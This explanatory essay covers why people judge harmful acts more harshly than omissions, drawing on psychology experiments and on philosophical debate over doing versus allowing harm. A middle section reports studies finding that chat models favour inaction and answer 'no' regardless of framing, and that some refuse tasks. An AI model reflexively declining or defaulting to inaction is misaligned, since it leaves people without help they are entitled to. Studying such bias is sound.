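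To test whether moral disapproval explains why acts seem more causal than omissions, Cushman and Young used some stories in which nobody does anything wrong. In one, Ed is driving to the theatre when a cord hanging from his car knocks a rock off a cliff. In another, Jack passes a rock that is about to fall and doesn't slow down to block it with his cord, because he would be late. People rated how far the driver was a cause of the fall, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). The average was 1.8 for acts like Ed's and 3.8 for omissions like Jack's. When the stories had a climber in place of the rock and the driver was taking five dying people to hospital, the averages were 2.3 and 4.2. Only 20 people judged each set of stories, but the difference was large in both, so moral disapproval can't be what creates it.

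One explanation is that Ed's car transfers force to the rock and Jack's does not. Another is that people judge causes by imagining that things had gone differently and, as norm theory suggests, find it easier to imagine someone not acting than to imagine an inactive person acting. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) compared these explanations in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, using several stories. In one, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position, and Ned either puts it there or finds it there and leaves it alone. Participants agreed more strongly that the outcome happened because of the act (6.25 out of 7) than because of the inaction (5.75).

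In a second version, the boat would also start if the gear was in neutral, which it was. Average agreement then fell to 2.72 for acts and 4.11 for inactions, so people now saw inaction as more of a cause than action. The transfer of force can't explain this reversal, because Ned's act still involves force and his inaction still doesn't. The other explanation can, because people who imagine Ned not moving the motor realise that the boat would have started anyway and discount what he did. When he does nothing, they are less likely to imagine what would have happened if he had acted.

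The reversal appeared again in a study that used new stories and had 1,695 participants. Henne and colleagues asked people how relevant the imagined alternatives were, but the answers did not account for the effect. The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that moral judgments might reverse when either of two causes would have been enough to produce a harm. That would be a good test of whether causation drives condemnation.

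### Removing the harm or the intention

Cushman and Young tested the link with condemnation by removing either the harm or the intention from a story. In one of four stories, a burglar fleeing a policeman either knocks over a barrel that hits a bystander or fails to stop it falling. In some versions he means this to happen, in others it is an accident, and in others he expects to cause harm but doesn't. Five hundred people rated how wrong the behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very):

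| Version | Act | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm that happens | 5.68 | 5.51 |
| Accidental harm | 2.73 | 2.41 |
| Attempted harm that fails | 4.86 | 5.15 |

The asymmetry disappeared when there was no harm to cause but remained when nobody intended harm. This supports causation over intention as the explanation, but only weakly, because the asymmetry was tiny to begin with. Cushman and Young suggest that people condemned these selfish offenders whether they acted or not.

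Their next experiment, which returned to dilemmas like the climber's, found larger differences. It relied on the fact that causation affects punishment more than it affects judgments of wrongness. If two people drive drunk and only one hits a child, most people think they behaved about equally badly but would punish the one who hit the child more. If people judge harmful acts more harshly than omissions because acts seem more causal, the asymmetry should be larger for punishment. The asymmetry was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness, and the difference went the same way in all six pairs of stories. But American law also punishes harmful acts more readily than harmful omissions, so participants may have been copying the law.

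None of these experiments tested whether the asymmetry shrinks when an act and an omission are made to seem equally causal. The replication by Jamison and colleagues didn't test this either. Participants gave slightly higher "causality" ratings for acts (d = 0.27 for John and 0.21 for Ellen), but they were rating whether John and Ellen understood that their behaviour would affect the victim, which is closer to a question about knowledge than about causation.

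### Acts reveal more about motives

Spranca and colleagues mention an observation by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that helps explain why acts are better evidence of bad motives. John has only a few ways of suggesting the dressing but many ways of not preventing Lendl from eating it, such as checking his phone, talking to the waiter or thinking about the match. Bennett considers this difference morally irrelevant, but it matters to an onlooker trying to work out what John wants.

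Suppose 1,000 players are in John's position and 100 of them want their rival to be ill. Half of those 100 recommend the dressing and half say nothing. Of the other 900, 10 recommend it innocently and 890 say nothing. The chance that a player is malicious is then:

- After a recommendation: 50 / (50 + 10) ≈ 83%
- After silence: 50 / (50 + 890) ≈ 5%

Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that people look harder at intentions when they blame than when they praise, because blame and punishment harm the target and can provoke retaliation. If so, this could explain why Sam, the mechanic, got extra blame for a harmful switch but no extra credit for a helpful one, though only if the harmful switch also seemed more intentional.

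In the original stories, though, readers already know what John wants. Even in the stricter comparison, where everyone agreed that his intention was the same, some people thought the recommendation was worse. Motive therefore probably explains part of the asymmetry. People may also infer intention from action without noticing. In Cushman and Young's harmless stories, participants thought drivers like Ed intended the outcome more than drivers like Jack, although this difference was only about a third as large as the difference in their judgments of causation.

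### Evidence of a choice

An omission often leaves no evidence that anyone chose it. DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission effect in moral cognition*, argue that this is why people judge omissions leniently. Accusing someone is risky unless others will support the accusation, which they are less likely to do without evidence.

To test this, the researchers gave some of the people in their stories a way to show that they had chosen to do nothing. *Fun With Causality and Morality*, a post by one of the researchers, describes a train heading for a person on the track and a control room with buttons that can divert it. Another button, labelled "Maintain Route", has no effect. Participants thought someone who pressed it should spend about 22 years in jail, the same as someone who killed a person by diverting a train. They thought someone who just stood there should get only a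 few years.

Pressing the useless "Maintain Route" button and standing still have the same effect on the train, so physical causation can't explain the difference in judgment. But this result doesn't separate evidence of a choice from evidence of motive. A person who presses the button has clearly noticed the danger and decided to let the victim die, whereas someone who stands still may have panicked.

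If people punish omissions less, a selfish person has a reason to choose them. *The omission strategy* describes a game in which one player, the taker, could take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the taker let a 15-second timer run out, the taker got 85 cents and the other player got nothing, which was worse for both than if the taker had taken 90 cents. Yet 28% of takers let the timer run out when nobody could punish them, and 51% did so when a third player could. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the figures were 21% and 49%.

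As the takers expected, third players punished the omission less than the act. In the first experiment, they deducted an average of 14.4 cents for letting the timer run out and 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents. When takers had to select the 85-cent outcome themselves, the deduction for it rose to 29.9 cents, and few chose it. The players who lost the money did not consider the omission significantly less wrong than the act, perhaps because they cared more about the outcome.

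DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban conclude that choosing omissions is a strategy, not a bias. In *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011), Jonathan Baron objects that a timer can also run out because someone is confused or can't decide, so takers may have been hiding their intentions rather than exploiting leniency towards omissions as such. Baron adds that fear of punishment can't explain reluctance to vaccinate, since parents are more likely to be punished for not vaccinating. Even if fear of punishment explained every choice, it wouldn't explain why third parties are lenient towards omissions. The game does show that people adjust their choices to how others will judge them, but Baron's vaccination example gives good reason to doubt that this is the main source of the preference for omissions.

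### Directness and physical contact

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three distinctions in the same set of dilemmas, in which someone sacrifices one person to save five. People judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, harm by physical contact worse than harm without it, and harm as a means to a goal worse than harm as a side effect. For example, bombing civilians to break an enemy's will uses their deaths as a means, while bombing a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die makes their deaths a side effect.

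When Cushman and Young reused these dilemmas, physical contact affected moral judgments about as much as acting did (d = 1.05 and 0.98). In the harmless versions, however, contact had no significant effect on judgments of causation or intention. Its effect on moral judgments therefore seems to need a separate explanation, and they suggest an emotional reaction to physically hurting someone. Greene (2016) describes a similar pattern, in which people are especially likely to disapprove when someone uses personal force, such as a push, and the harm is a means to an end.

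Harm can be more or less direct even without physical contact. Royzman and Baron (2002) asked people to compare two acts with the same result, one of which harmed the victim directly. Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated two of Royzman and Baron's scenarios in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (2021). In one, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver and can either lower his priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In the other, a zookeeper can save most of the animals from a parasite either by poisoning five species that carry it or by poisoning the parasite, though this will also kill five species.

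On average, people thought the direct method was worse. Among 46 students in Hong Kong, the effect was 0.55 for the liver scenario and 0.41 for the zoo scenario. Among 314 Americans, it was 0.24 for the liver and 0.36 for the zoo. Royzman and Baron had found an effect of 0.70 across eight scenarios, so the preference for indirect harm seems real but probably smaller than they first reported.

Both options in these scenarios are acts, so the results don't show that directness explains the act–omission asymmetry. Royzman and Baron's third study, with 69 people, is more relevant. It found a smaller asymmetry when the harm was indirect, as we would expect if acts usually seem worse because they harm more directly. Ziano and colleagues did not repeat that study, and Cushman and Young question its interpretation. In their harmless stories, people saw side effects as less intended than means, but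 no less caused, so people may judge indirect harm less harshly because it seems less deliberate.

### Duties and protected values

A person's role can make them responsible for a failure to act, as when a lifeguard watches a swimmer drown. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, tested the effect of roles by varying whether the offender and victim were friends or strangers, and whether they were equals or superior and subordinate. In three experiments, people judged acts such as lying to be worse than omissions such as deliberately withholding the truth, but the gap was larger when the offender's role carried less responsibility. When judging people in responsible roles, participants seemed to focus more on the outcome than on how it came about.

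Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) discuss the view that a social role is a set of norms, so the same behaviour can break a rule for one person and not for another. This fits the suggestion that people judge John less harshly because his silence broke a weaker rule. Social roles may also affect judgments of causation, since Henne and colleagues note that people tend to pick out morally bad events as causes. A lifeguard's inaction could therefore seem both more wrong and more of a cause than a passer-by's.

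Some people also refuse to break certain rules, whatever the benefit. Ritov and Baron (1999) studied protected values, which are things such as human lives or an endangered species that people refuse to trade for anything else. They argued that these values come from rules about what one may do, so people who hold them object to taking part in the harm, even if refusing leads to more of it. In one of their problems, participants could divert a food truck from a smaller group of starving people to a larger one, but they tended to leave it on course. The preference for the more harmful omission was stronger when protected values were involved.

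Bartels and Medin (2007) challenged the finding that people with protected values pay less attention to consequences. One way of asking the questions reproduced it, but another showed that people with protected values were more sensitive than others to how much was at stake. This makes sense if they care a great deal about what they refuse to trade, and it suggests that earlier methods had drawn their attention to the forbidden act.

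In later studies, Bartels (2008) asked people about policies that either damaged a resource to prevent greater damage or allowed the greater damage to happen. When people judged a harmful policy by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules against harm. When they judged both policies together, their approval depended on the total damage, not on whether the policy caused or allowed it. By contrast, many people who compared John's endings still condemned the act more. But Lendl's illness was the same in both endings, so neither was less harmful. People may also follow stricter rules about harming a person than about damaging a resource.

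### Relevant and irrelevant differences

Motive and duty are the easiest explanations to defend. Someone who goes out of their way to hurt a rival is probably more dangerous than someone who fails to speak up, and a lifeguard has accepted a responsibility that a passer-by hasn't. If these explained the whole asymmetry, people would mostly be making reasonable judgments from limited information. The need for evidence also gives courts a good reason to be cautious about punishing omissions, but this reason is much weaker for a reader who already knows that the person chose to let the victim die.

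According to Cushman and Greene (2011), physical force affects people's moral intuitions, but they tend to regard it as irrelevant, whereas they readily cite causation and intention to justify their judgments. Few would argue that killing someone by pushing them is worse than killing them by flipping a switch because the push involves physical force.

Causation is the hardest case, because people do think it matters who caused a harm. But if Henne and colleagues are right, John's silence seems less of a cause partly because people don't readily imagine him speaking up, which is a fact about them, not John. Cushman and Young suspect that many people would accept, if asked, that an omission can cause harm just as an act can. They think people may still turn the difference they sense into a moral rule, like the participant who wrote that "inaction is more just than action". Whether that origin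 discredits the rule is a philosophical question, as it is for the rules behind protected values.

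## Acts and omissions in judgments by and about machines

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, but their judgments of acts and omissions can differ from people's. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that four popular models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a tendency people hardly showed.

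The first of their four studies compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative American sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study's 22 problems. Nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good, and the models answered these more altruistically than people did. The other 13, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, set the greater good against a moral rule. The models usually endorsed inaction in these, whether or not acting would break the rule, so a strict attachment to moral rules doesn't explain their answers.

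### Telling inaction from "no"

If "no" always means doing nothing, a model that prefers inaction gives the same answers as one that merely tends to say "no". Rewording the question separates them. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone whose roommate needs help during an important call. Suppose that in one version the call is under way, so helping means leaving it, and in another the person is already with the roommate and the call is about to start. Three simple respondents would then answer as follows:

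| Situation | Question | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" | Always prefers helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | No | No | Yes |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call instead of helping? | Yes | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | No | Yes |

Researchers can tell the first two respondents apart with the second question but not the first. A real model may have both tendencies, and researchers can measure each by averaging over the other.

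Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas along these lines in a second study, with 474 people, and found both tendencies in the models. They found both again in a third study, with 491 people, which used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly.

404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Whether a choice was expressed as "yes" or "no" had a smaller effect on the models. It changed the four models' choices by between 9.8 and 33.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.6 points for people.

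Someone who thinks we have a stronger duty not to withdraw help than to start giving it could defend part of the first gap. The second gap is indefensible as a moral view because only the word for the choice changes.

### Where the tendencies come from

Developers first train a language model to predict text. To make a chatbot, they then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, so that it behaves as they want. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot strongly favoured both inaction and "no". The version without fine-tuning did neither, and nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

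This is fairly good evidence that chatbot training produced both tendencies in Llama 3.1, since imitating human writing was not enough to produce them. It is weaker evidence about the other models, whose developers have not released versions without fine-tuning for comparison. It also doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible. Perhaps the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training penalise advice to do something harmful more than advice to let harm happen, and the model learns this asymmetry from them, but none of these studies tested that.

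### How much depends on the wording

Small changes to a question can reverse a model's moral judgments even when the changes have nothing to do with action. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In some scenarios the car could continue ahead or swerve. Using Takemoto's method, Oh and Demberg found that Llama 2 preferred action, the opposite of what Cheung and colleagues found in later models.

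They then changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's preferences. In Takemoto's scenarios, some features had also appeared more often under one label than the other, so a model that favored that label would seem to favor those features. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, several apparent preferences vanished and some models seemed to choose at random. They concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

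A model's refusal to answer the trolley problem can look like a moral preference for inaction. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models "Should I pull the lever?" a thousand times each. GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, which reasons before answering, said "yes" 99.2% of the time. Reasoning appeared to have made the model more willing to sacrifice one person for several.

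Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* and got "yes" from GPT-4o 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same model answered "yes" to the same question only 14% of the time. It said "no" about as often, and in the remaining 69% of cases it refused or gave no clear answer. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, "yes" rose to 99%. That change alone proves little, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do. But describing the scenario in full, instead of referring to it by name, raised "yes" to 100% without changing the moral question.

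Wording did not always change the answer. In a second dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said "yes" to any of the four versions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, rarely or never endorsed pushing when asked "Should I?", but called it permissible 92% of the time. It said "yes" to every version of the lever question, including one that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

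A tendency to answer "no" may not extend beyond moral dilemmas either. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. Braun's counts suggest otherwise. Each model answered 3,394 English questions beginning "Do you agree" and the same questions beginning "Do you disagree". A consistent model would answer "no" to one question in each pair, or 3,394 times. The smallest model, Llama 3.1, did so 1,115 + 1,390 = 2,505 times, so it leaned towards "yes". Three of the other four models also answered "no" fewer than 3,394 times, and GPT-4o did so slightly more often than that.

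Cheung and colleagues deliberately varied the wording and found the same tendencies in three sets of problems, so their results are less fragile than results from a single question, though the exact percentages probably depend on how they asked the questions.

### Newer models

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the model must say whether it would tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether it would stop the friend. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, so the answers can't come from a settled view about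 the deer. Answering "yes" to both is equally inconsistent, but favours action.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

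Most models were consistent most of the time, and three of these seven leaned towards action, including GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues had also tested. In each of three model families, the larger version answered "no" to both less often than the smaller one.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to apply each of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. In scenarios drawn at random from the full pool, the average rate of answering "no" to both was 17% rather than 30% for the eight main models, and 7.5% rather than 17% for five others that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the models favour inaction more than people do.

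A more serious problem is that "no" meant inaction in every question, so the test can't separate the two tendencies that Cheung and colleagues distinguished. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, and varied which answer came first. On a scale from −1, the strongest pull towards "no", to 1, the strongest towards "yes", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first. Of this, −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its place as the last option. Much of Sonnet 4.5's apparent preference for inaction may therefore be an attraction to the word "no".

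Not all the newer models in Huang's study showed that attraction. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes", and GPT-5.6 Luna barely favoured either word. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects when it reasoned at length. Luna did tend to affirm whatever the question asked, whether that meant approving or opposing, even when letters replaced "yes" and "no". Its score for this was 0.42. But when Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the score fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too close to zero to count as an effect.

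So the tendency to say "no" persists in some recent models and has disappeared or reversed in others. It is less clear whether the preference for inaction persists, because Huang did not measure it and Lee and colleagues could not isolate it. Neither study included the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

Both studies tried ways of getting more consistent answers. In Lee and colleagues' study, asking models to think step by step cut the average rate of answering "no" to both questions from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of answering "yes" to both from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the same situation with the default reversed raised the rate of double "no" to 57%. Huang had more success by letting models state their decisions in their own words. The models committed to a decision in 97.5% of cases, and their decisions largely agreed with separate ratings of how acceptable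 each option was. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually let it answer freely, so a bias that appears only in one-word answers may affect them less.

### Refusal in developers' rules

Besides advising users not to act, a chatbot can itself omit to act by declining to help. The Decoder describes a set of 100 ethically difficult requests to which models responded very differently. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked.

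The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 treats failing to help as a real downside and says that refusing is not automatically safe. It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make biological weapons. These limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop other people from making such weapons. Claude can therefore always obey every prohibition at once by refusing.

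OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, has a similar structure. Its 2025 versions told models not to refuse a request unless the rules required it, and not to enforce law or morality on their own initiative, for example by reporting wrongdoing.

Both companies thus count unhelpfulness as a failing, but hold their models to a stricter standard for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. One practical reason is that a model told to prevent harm by any means might take drastic action on a mistaken belief, whereas a user who is mistakenly refused can usually look for help elsewhere. This reason is weaker when the user has no other source of help, or when the model is partway through a task that is dangerous to abandon.

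### Robots that fail to intervene

People seem to hold robots to a different standard from humans. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle and colleagues (2015) asked people about a repairman or a repair robot who could divert a runaway train, killing one person to save four. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the human to, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found similar judgments of robots in Japan and the United States.

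People may judge a machine more leniently than a human for causing harm by acting. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) cites research by Wilson and colleagues in which people judged a human more wrong and more blameworthy than an AI system for the same harmful action. They also judged the human's action more intentional, which could explain part of the difference. In stories about crashes, however, both people and language models have tended to blame machines more than humans.

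The extra blame for a robot's inaction fits the view that judgments of omissions depend on what someone's role requires. People can sympathise with a repairman who fails to act because he is frightened or cannot bring himself to kill. But they may see a repair robot as a device for producing the best result, so its inaction looks more like a malfunction than moral reluctance.

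## Whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it

Many people who condemn John's recommendation more than his silence would say that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philosophers call this the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm, so doing harm takes more to justify. The act–omission asymmetry could be a sound response to a real moral difference if the doctrine is true, but much of ordinary morality is false if it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that we should then have no objection to bombing innocent civilians when this would reduce the total number of deaths in a war, and that our failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles would deserve an outcry. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its outcomes,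 reject the doctrine, while nearly all their opponents accept some form of it.

Doing harm and allowing it don't quite match commission and omission. In an example by the philosopher Philippa Foot, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up. Someone who phones a lawyer to cancel a regular payment to a starving child acts, but arguably only allows the child to die.

### The two men at the bathtub

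The best-known argument against the doctrine comes from the philosopher James Rachels, in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and the same plan. But as Jones enters the bathroom, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. The argument then runs:

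1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Jones behaves no better than Smith.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would have behaved better than Smith.

Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He thinks people believe otherwise because most of the killings they hear about are murders, whereas most of the cases of letting die they hear about involve humane doctors. People mistake this difference in motive for a difference between killing and letting die. Rachels wants doctors to apply his conclusion in practice. If a patient dying in agony from throat cancer asks for an end to it, a lethal injection would be kinder than withholding treatment, which may prolong the pain.

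Scott Hill denies that Smith's and Jones's cases are alike. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith could not merely let his cousin die. Hill imagines another man who finds his cousin already drowning and decides to kill him anyway. This man seems worse than either Smith or Jones, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But a man who kills a child already about to die may also seem unusually cruel, which would explain the reaction equally well.

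Frances Kamm questions whether Jones behaves as badly as Smith. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Few people can have firm views about such a strange case, so it is weak evidence against the much clearer impression that the two men are equally bad.

The last premise is the weakest. Shelly Kagan, who also rejects the doctrine, objects that it depends on each moral factor adding the same amount wherever it appears. Factors might instead combine in ways that make one matter a great deal in one pair of cases and not at all in another. Other matched pairs do suggest that killing is worse than letting die. Most people think it wrong to run someone over on the way to saving five others, but permissible to leave one person to drown in order to save five. If a single pair could settle the matter, this one would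 contradict the bathtub pair, which suggests that killing is no worse.

Quinn (1989) argues in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* that the doctrine is compatible with Smith and Jones being equally blameworthy in the bathtub case. The doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify a harm, while blame for an unjustified harm depends mostly on other things, such as motive. For example, the police can enter a home without permission for reasons that would not justify an ordinary citizen doing so, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. Similarly, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, but neither Smith nor Jones has one.

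If Quinn is right, the stories about John and Ellen are a poor test of the doctrine, because neither character has any justification. Someone could accept the doctrine and still blame John equally for speaking and for keeping quiet. The vaccine problem is a better test, since a parent has a good reason to act and has to decide whether that reason is good enough.

### Accounts of the difference

Kagan and Jonathan Bennett also attack the doctrine by trying to say what distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. They argue that no account both fits the clear cases and identifies a difference that matters morally.

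One suggestion is that people cause the harm they do and merely fail to prevent the harm they allow. But according to most theories of causation, if a gardener's plants die for lack of water, the gardener's failure to water them is a cause of their death.

Another proposed way to distinguish doing harm from allowing it is to ask whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. This test correctly counts holding a swimmer's head under water as doing harm and failing to rescue a drowning stranger as allowing it. In Kagan's counterexample, a king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves after squandering his own inheritance. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test implies that the king killed him, when the king only let him die.

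Asking whether the harm would have happened in the person's absence gives the wrong answer in other cases. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines a Gestapo officer who tortures a prisoner to death when a colleague would otherwise have done the same. The prisoner would have died anyway, but the officer plainly killed him. If we ask instead whether the harm would have happened had the person behaved differently, the test no longer separates doing harm from allowing it, because a bystander who behaved differently would have saved the drowning stranger.

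Bennett's own account builds on the observation that John has many ways of not preventing Lendl's illness but few ways of recommending the dressing. On this account, people do harm if most of the other things they could have done would have avoided it, and allow harm if most would not. Someone who pours salt on a slug counts as killing it, because almost anything else they could have done would have spared it. Someone who leaves a slug in the path of a car allows it to die, because only a few movements would have saved it. The number of alternatives hardly seems to matter morally. Bennett suggests that people care about the distinction because harm is usually harder to avoid when few alternatives would avoid it. Bennett sees no moral difference between doing and allowing harm when the harm is equally easy to avoid.

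Quinn objects with two cases. In the first, Henry is in a sealed room, and if he keeps still, dust will settle on an electrical circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's account Henry does harm by keeping still. In the second case, the room has a motion detector instead, and any movement will set off the explosion. On Bennett's account, Henry merely allows Bill to die if he waves an arm. Yet Henry seems to allow Bill's death in the first case and to do harm in the second, the reverse of what Bennett's account implies.

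Bennett replies that people can do harm by keeping still, as when someone who has ended up sitting on another person's chest stays there until that person suffocates. The example is good, but it doesn't show that waving an arm at a motion detector is a way of letting someone die. Bennett may have found a morally trivial distinction other than the one most people care about. If so, its triviality is no argument against the doctrine, though defenders still need an account of their own.

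### Rescue and authority over one's body

On Foot's account, people do harm if they start a chain of events that leads to it, or keep the chain going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to such a chain or fail to stop it. Foot connects this distinction with negative rights, which are rights against interference, and positive rights, which are rights to be helped. Negative rights are usually stronger, so it takes more to justify interfering with people than to justify not helping them.

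In one of Foot's rescue cases, you are driving along a narrow path to save five people from the rising tide, and you can reach them in time only by running over someone on the path. Driving on would start the chain of events that kills that person, whereas stopping would let the tide kill the five. Kagan points out that this difference can't fully explain why driving on is forbidden, because driving on also actively saves five people. A defender of the distinction between doing and allowing harm must add that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good.

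Many people think a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one, which seems to count against Foot. Saving four extra lives may sometimes justify killing someone, but it doesn't follow that killing needs no special justification. Kamm imagines a case with five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, it would make no difference whether the bystander diverted the trolley, but diverting it seems clearly wrong.

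Quinn argues that negative rights should be stronger because otherwise a person's body would not be their own. If others were permitted to injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your refusal would make no difference. Quinn writes that your body would then seem "to belong to the human community". For it to be yours, your say over it must sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs.

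Howard-Snyder replies that Quinn's argument supports having some strong rights, but not rights against interference in particular. A society could also give people authority by putting rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half. That would be absurd, but Quinn hasn't explained why putting rights against interference first is any better.

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to fill this gap with a story about Bob, who will die of a snake bite unless he gets to hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who can't move. Bob could stop it with his car but drives on to the hospital. In another, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob pushes it down a slope, where it kills Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder.

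Woollard explains the difference through two ways of intruding on what belongs to someone else. If Bob pushes the boulder, his behaviour intrudes on Victor's body. If morality required Bob to stop the boulder with his car, Victor's needs would intrude on what belongs to Bob. For anything to belong to people, they need protection from both kinds of intrusion. Morality therefore needs strong rules against doing harm and some freedom to allow it, whereas a rule about the upper half of the body would not give this protection.

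This is the best answer to Howard-Snyder, and it makes the doctrine harder to reject. Woollard says that opponents must deny that anything truly belongs to anyone, even their own body. A consequentialist could accept that, and add that treating bodies as private property usually has good results. So Woollard's argument will mainly persuade people who already think that their authority over their body is more than a useful convention. It also doesn't settle how strong the protection is, and so how many lives would justify overriding it.

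### Switching off a life-support machine

A doctor who switches off a ventilator acts, but the patient dies of an illness the doctor did not cause. Rachels argued that it makes no moral difference whether this is classified as killing or letting die. Letting someone die is itself something a doctor does, and if death is no worse for the patient than going on living, the usual reason for not causing it doesn't apply.

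Whether an act counts as doing or allowing harm matters a great deal to defenders of the doctrine. Suppose a doctor has put one patient on a ventilator, and five more arrive who will die without it. If the doctor unplugs the first patient, she seems to allow harm. But suppose someone jumps from a burning building, and an enemy pulls away the net that a firefighter has put below. The enemy seems to kill the person who jumped. Both the doctor and the enemy remove a barrier that was keeping someone alive.

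According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm. Samuel Rickless counts these two cases as allowing harm, and thinks pulling away the net seems like killing only because the enemy is malicious. Counting the removal of a barrier as allowing harm is awkward for guns, since in many of them the trigger fires the bullet by removing something that was holding back a spring. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing a barrier as a separate category. They think people should give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

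Woollard's solution depends on who owns the barrier. Suppose Bob's parked car is about to stop the boulder, and Bob drives it away to get to hospital. Bob withdraws his own help, so he allows Victor to die. If the car is Victor's, Bob removes Victor's protection by driving it away, and so does harm. By the same reasoning, a hospital that switches off its own ventilator seems to allow the patient to die, while an intruder who switches it off kills the patient.

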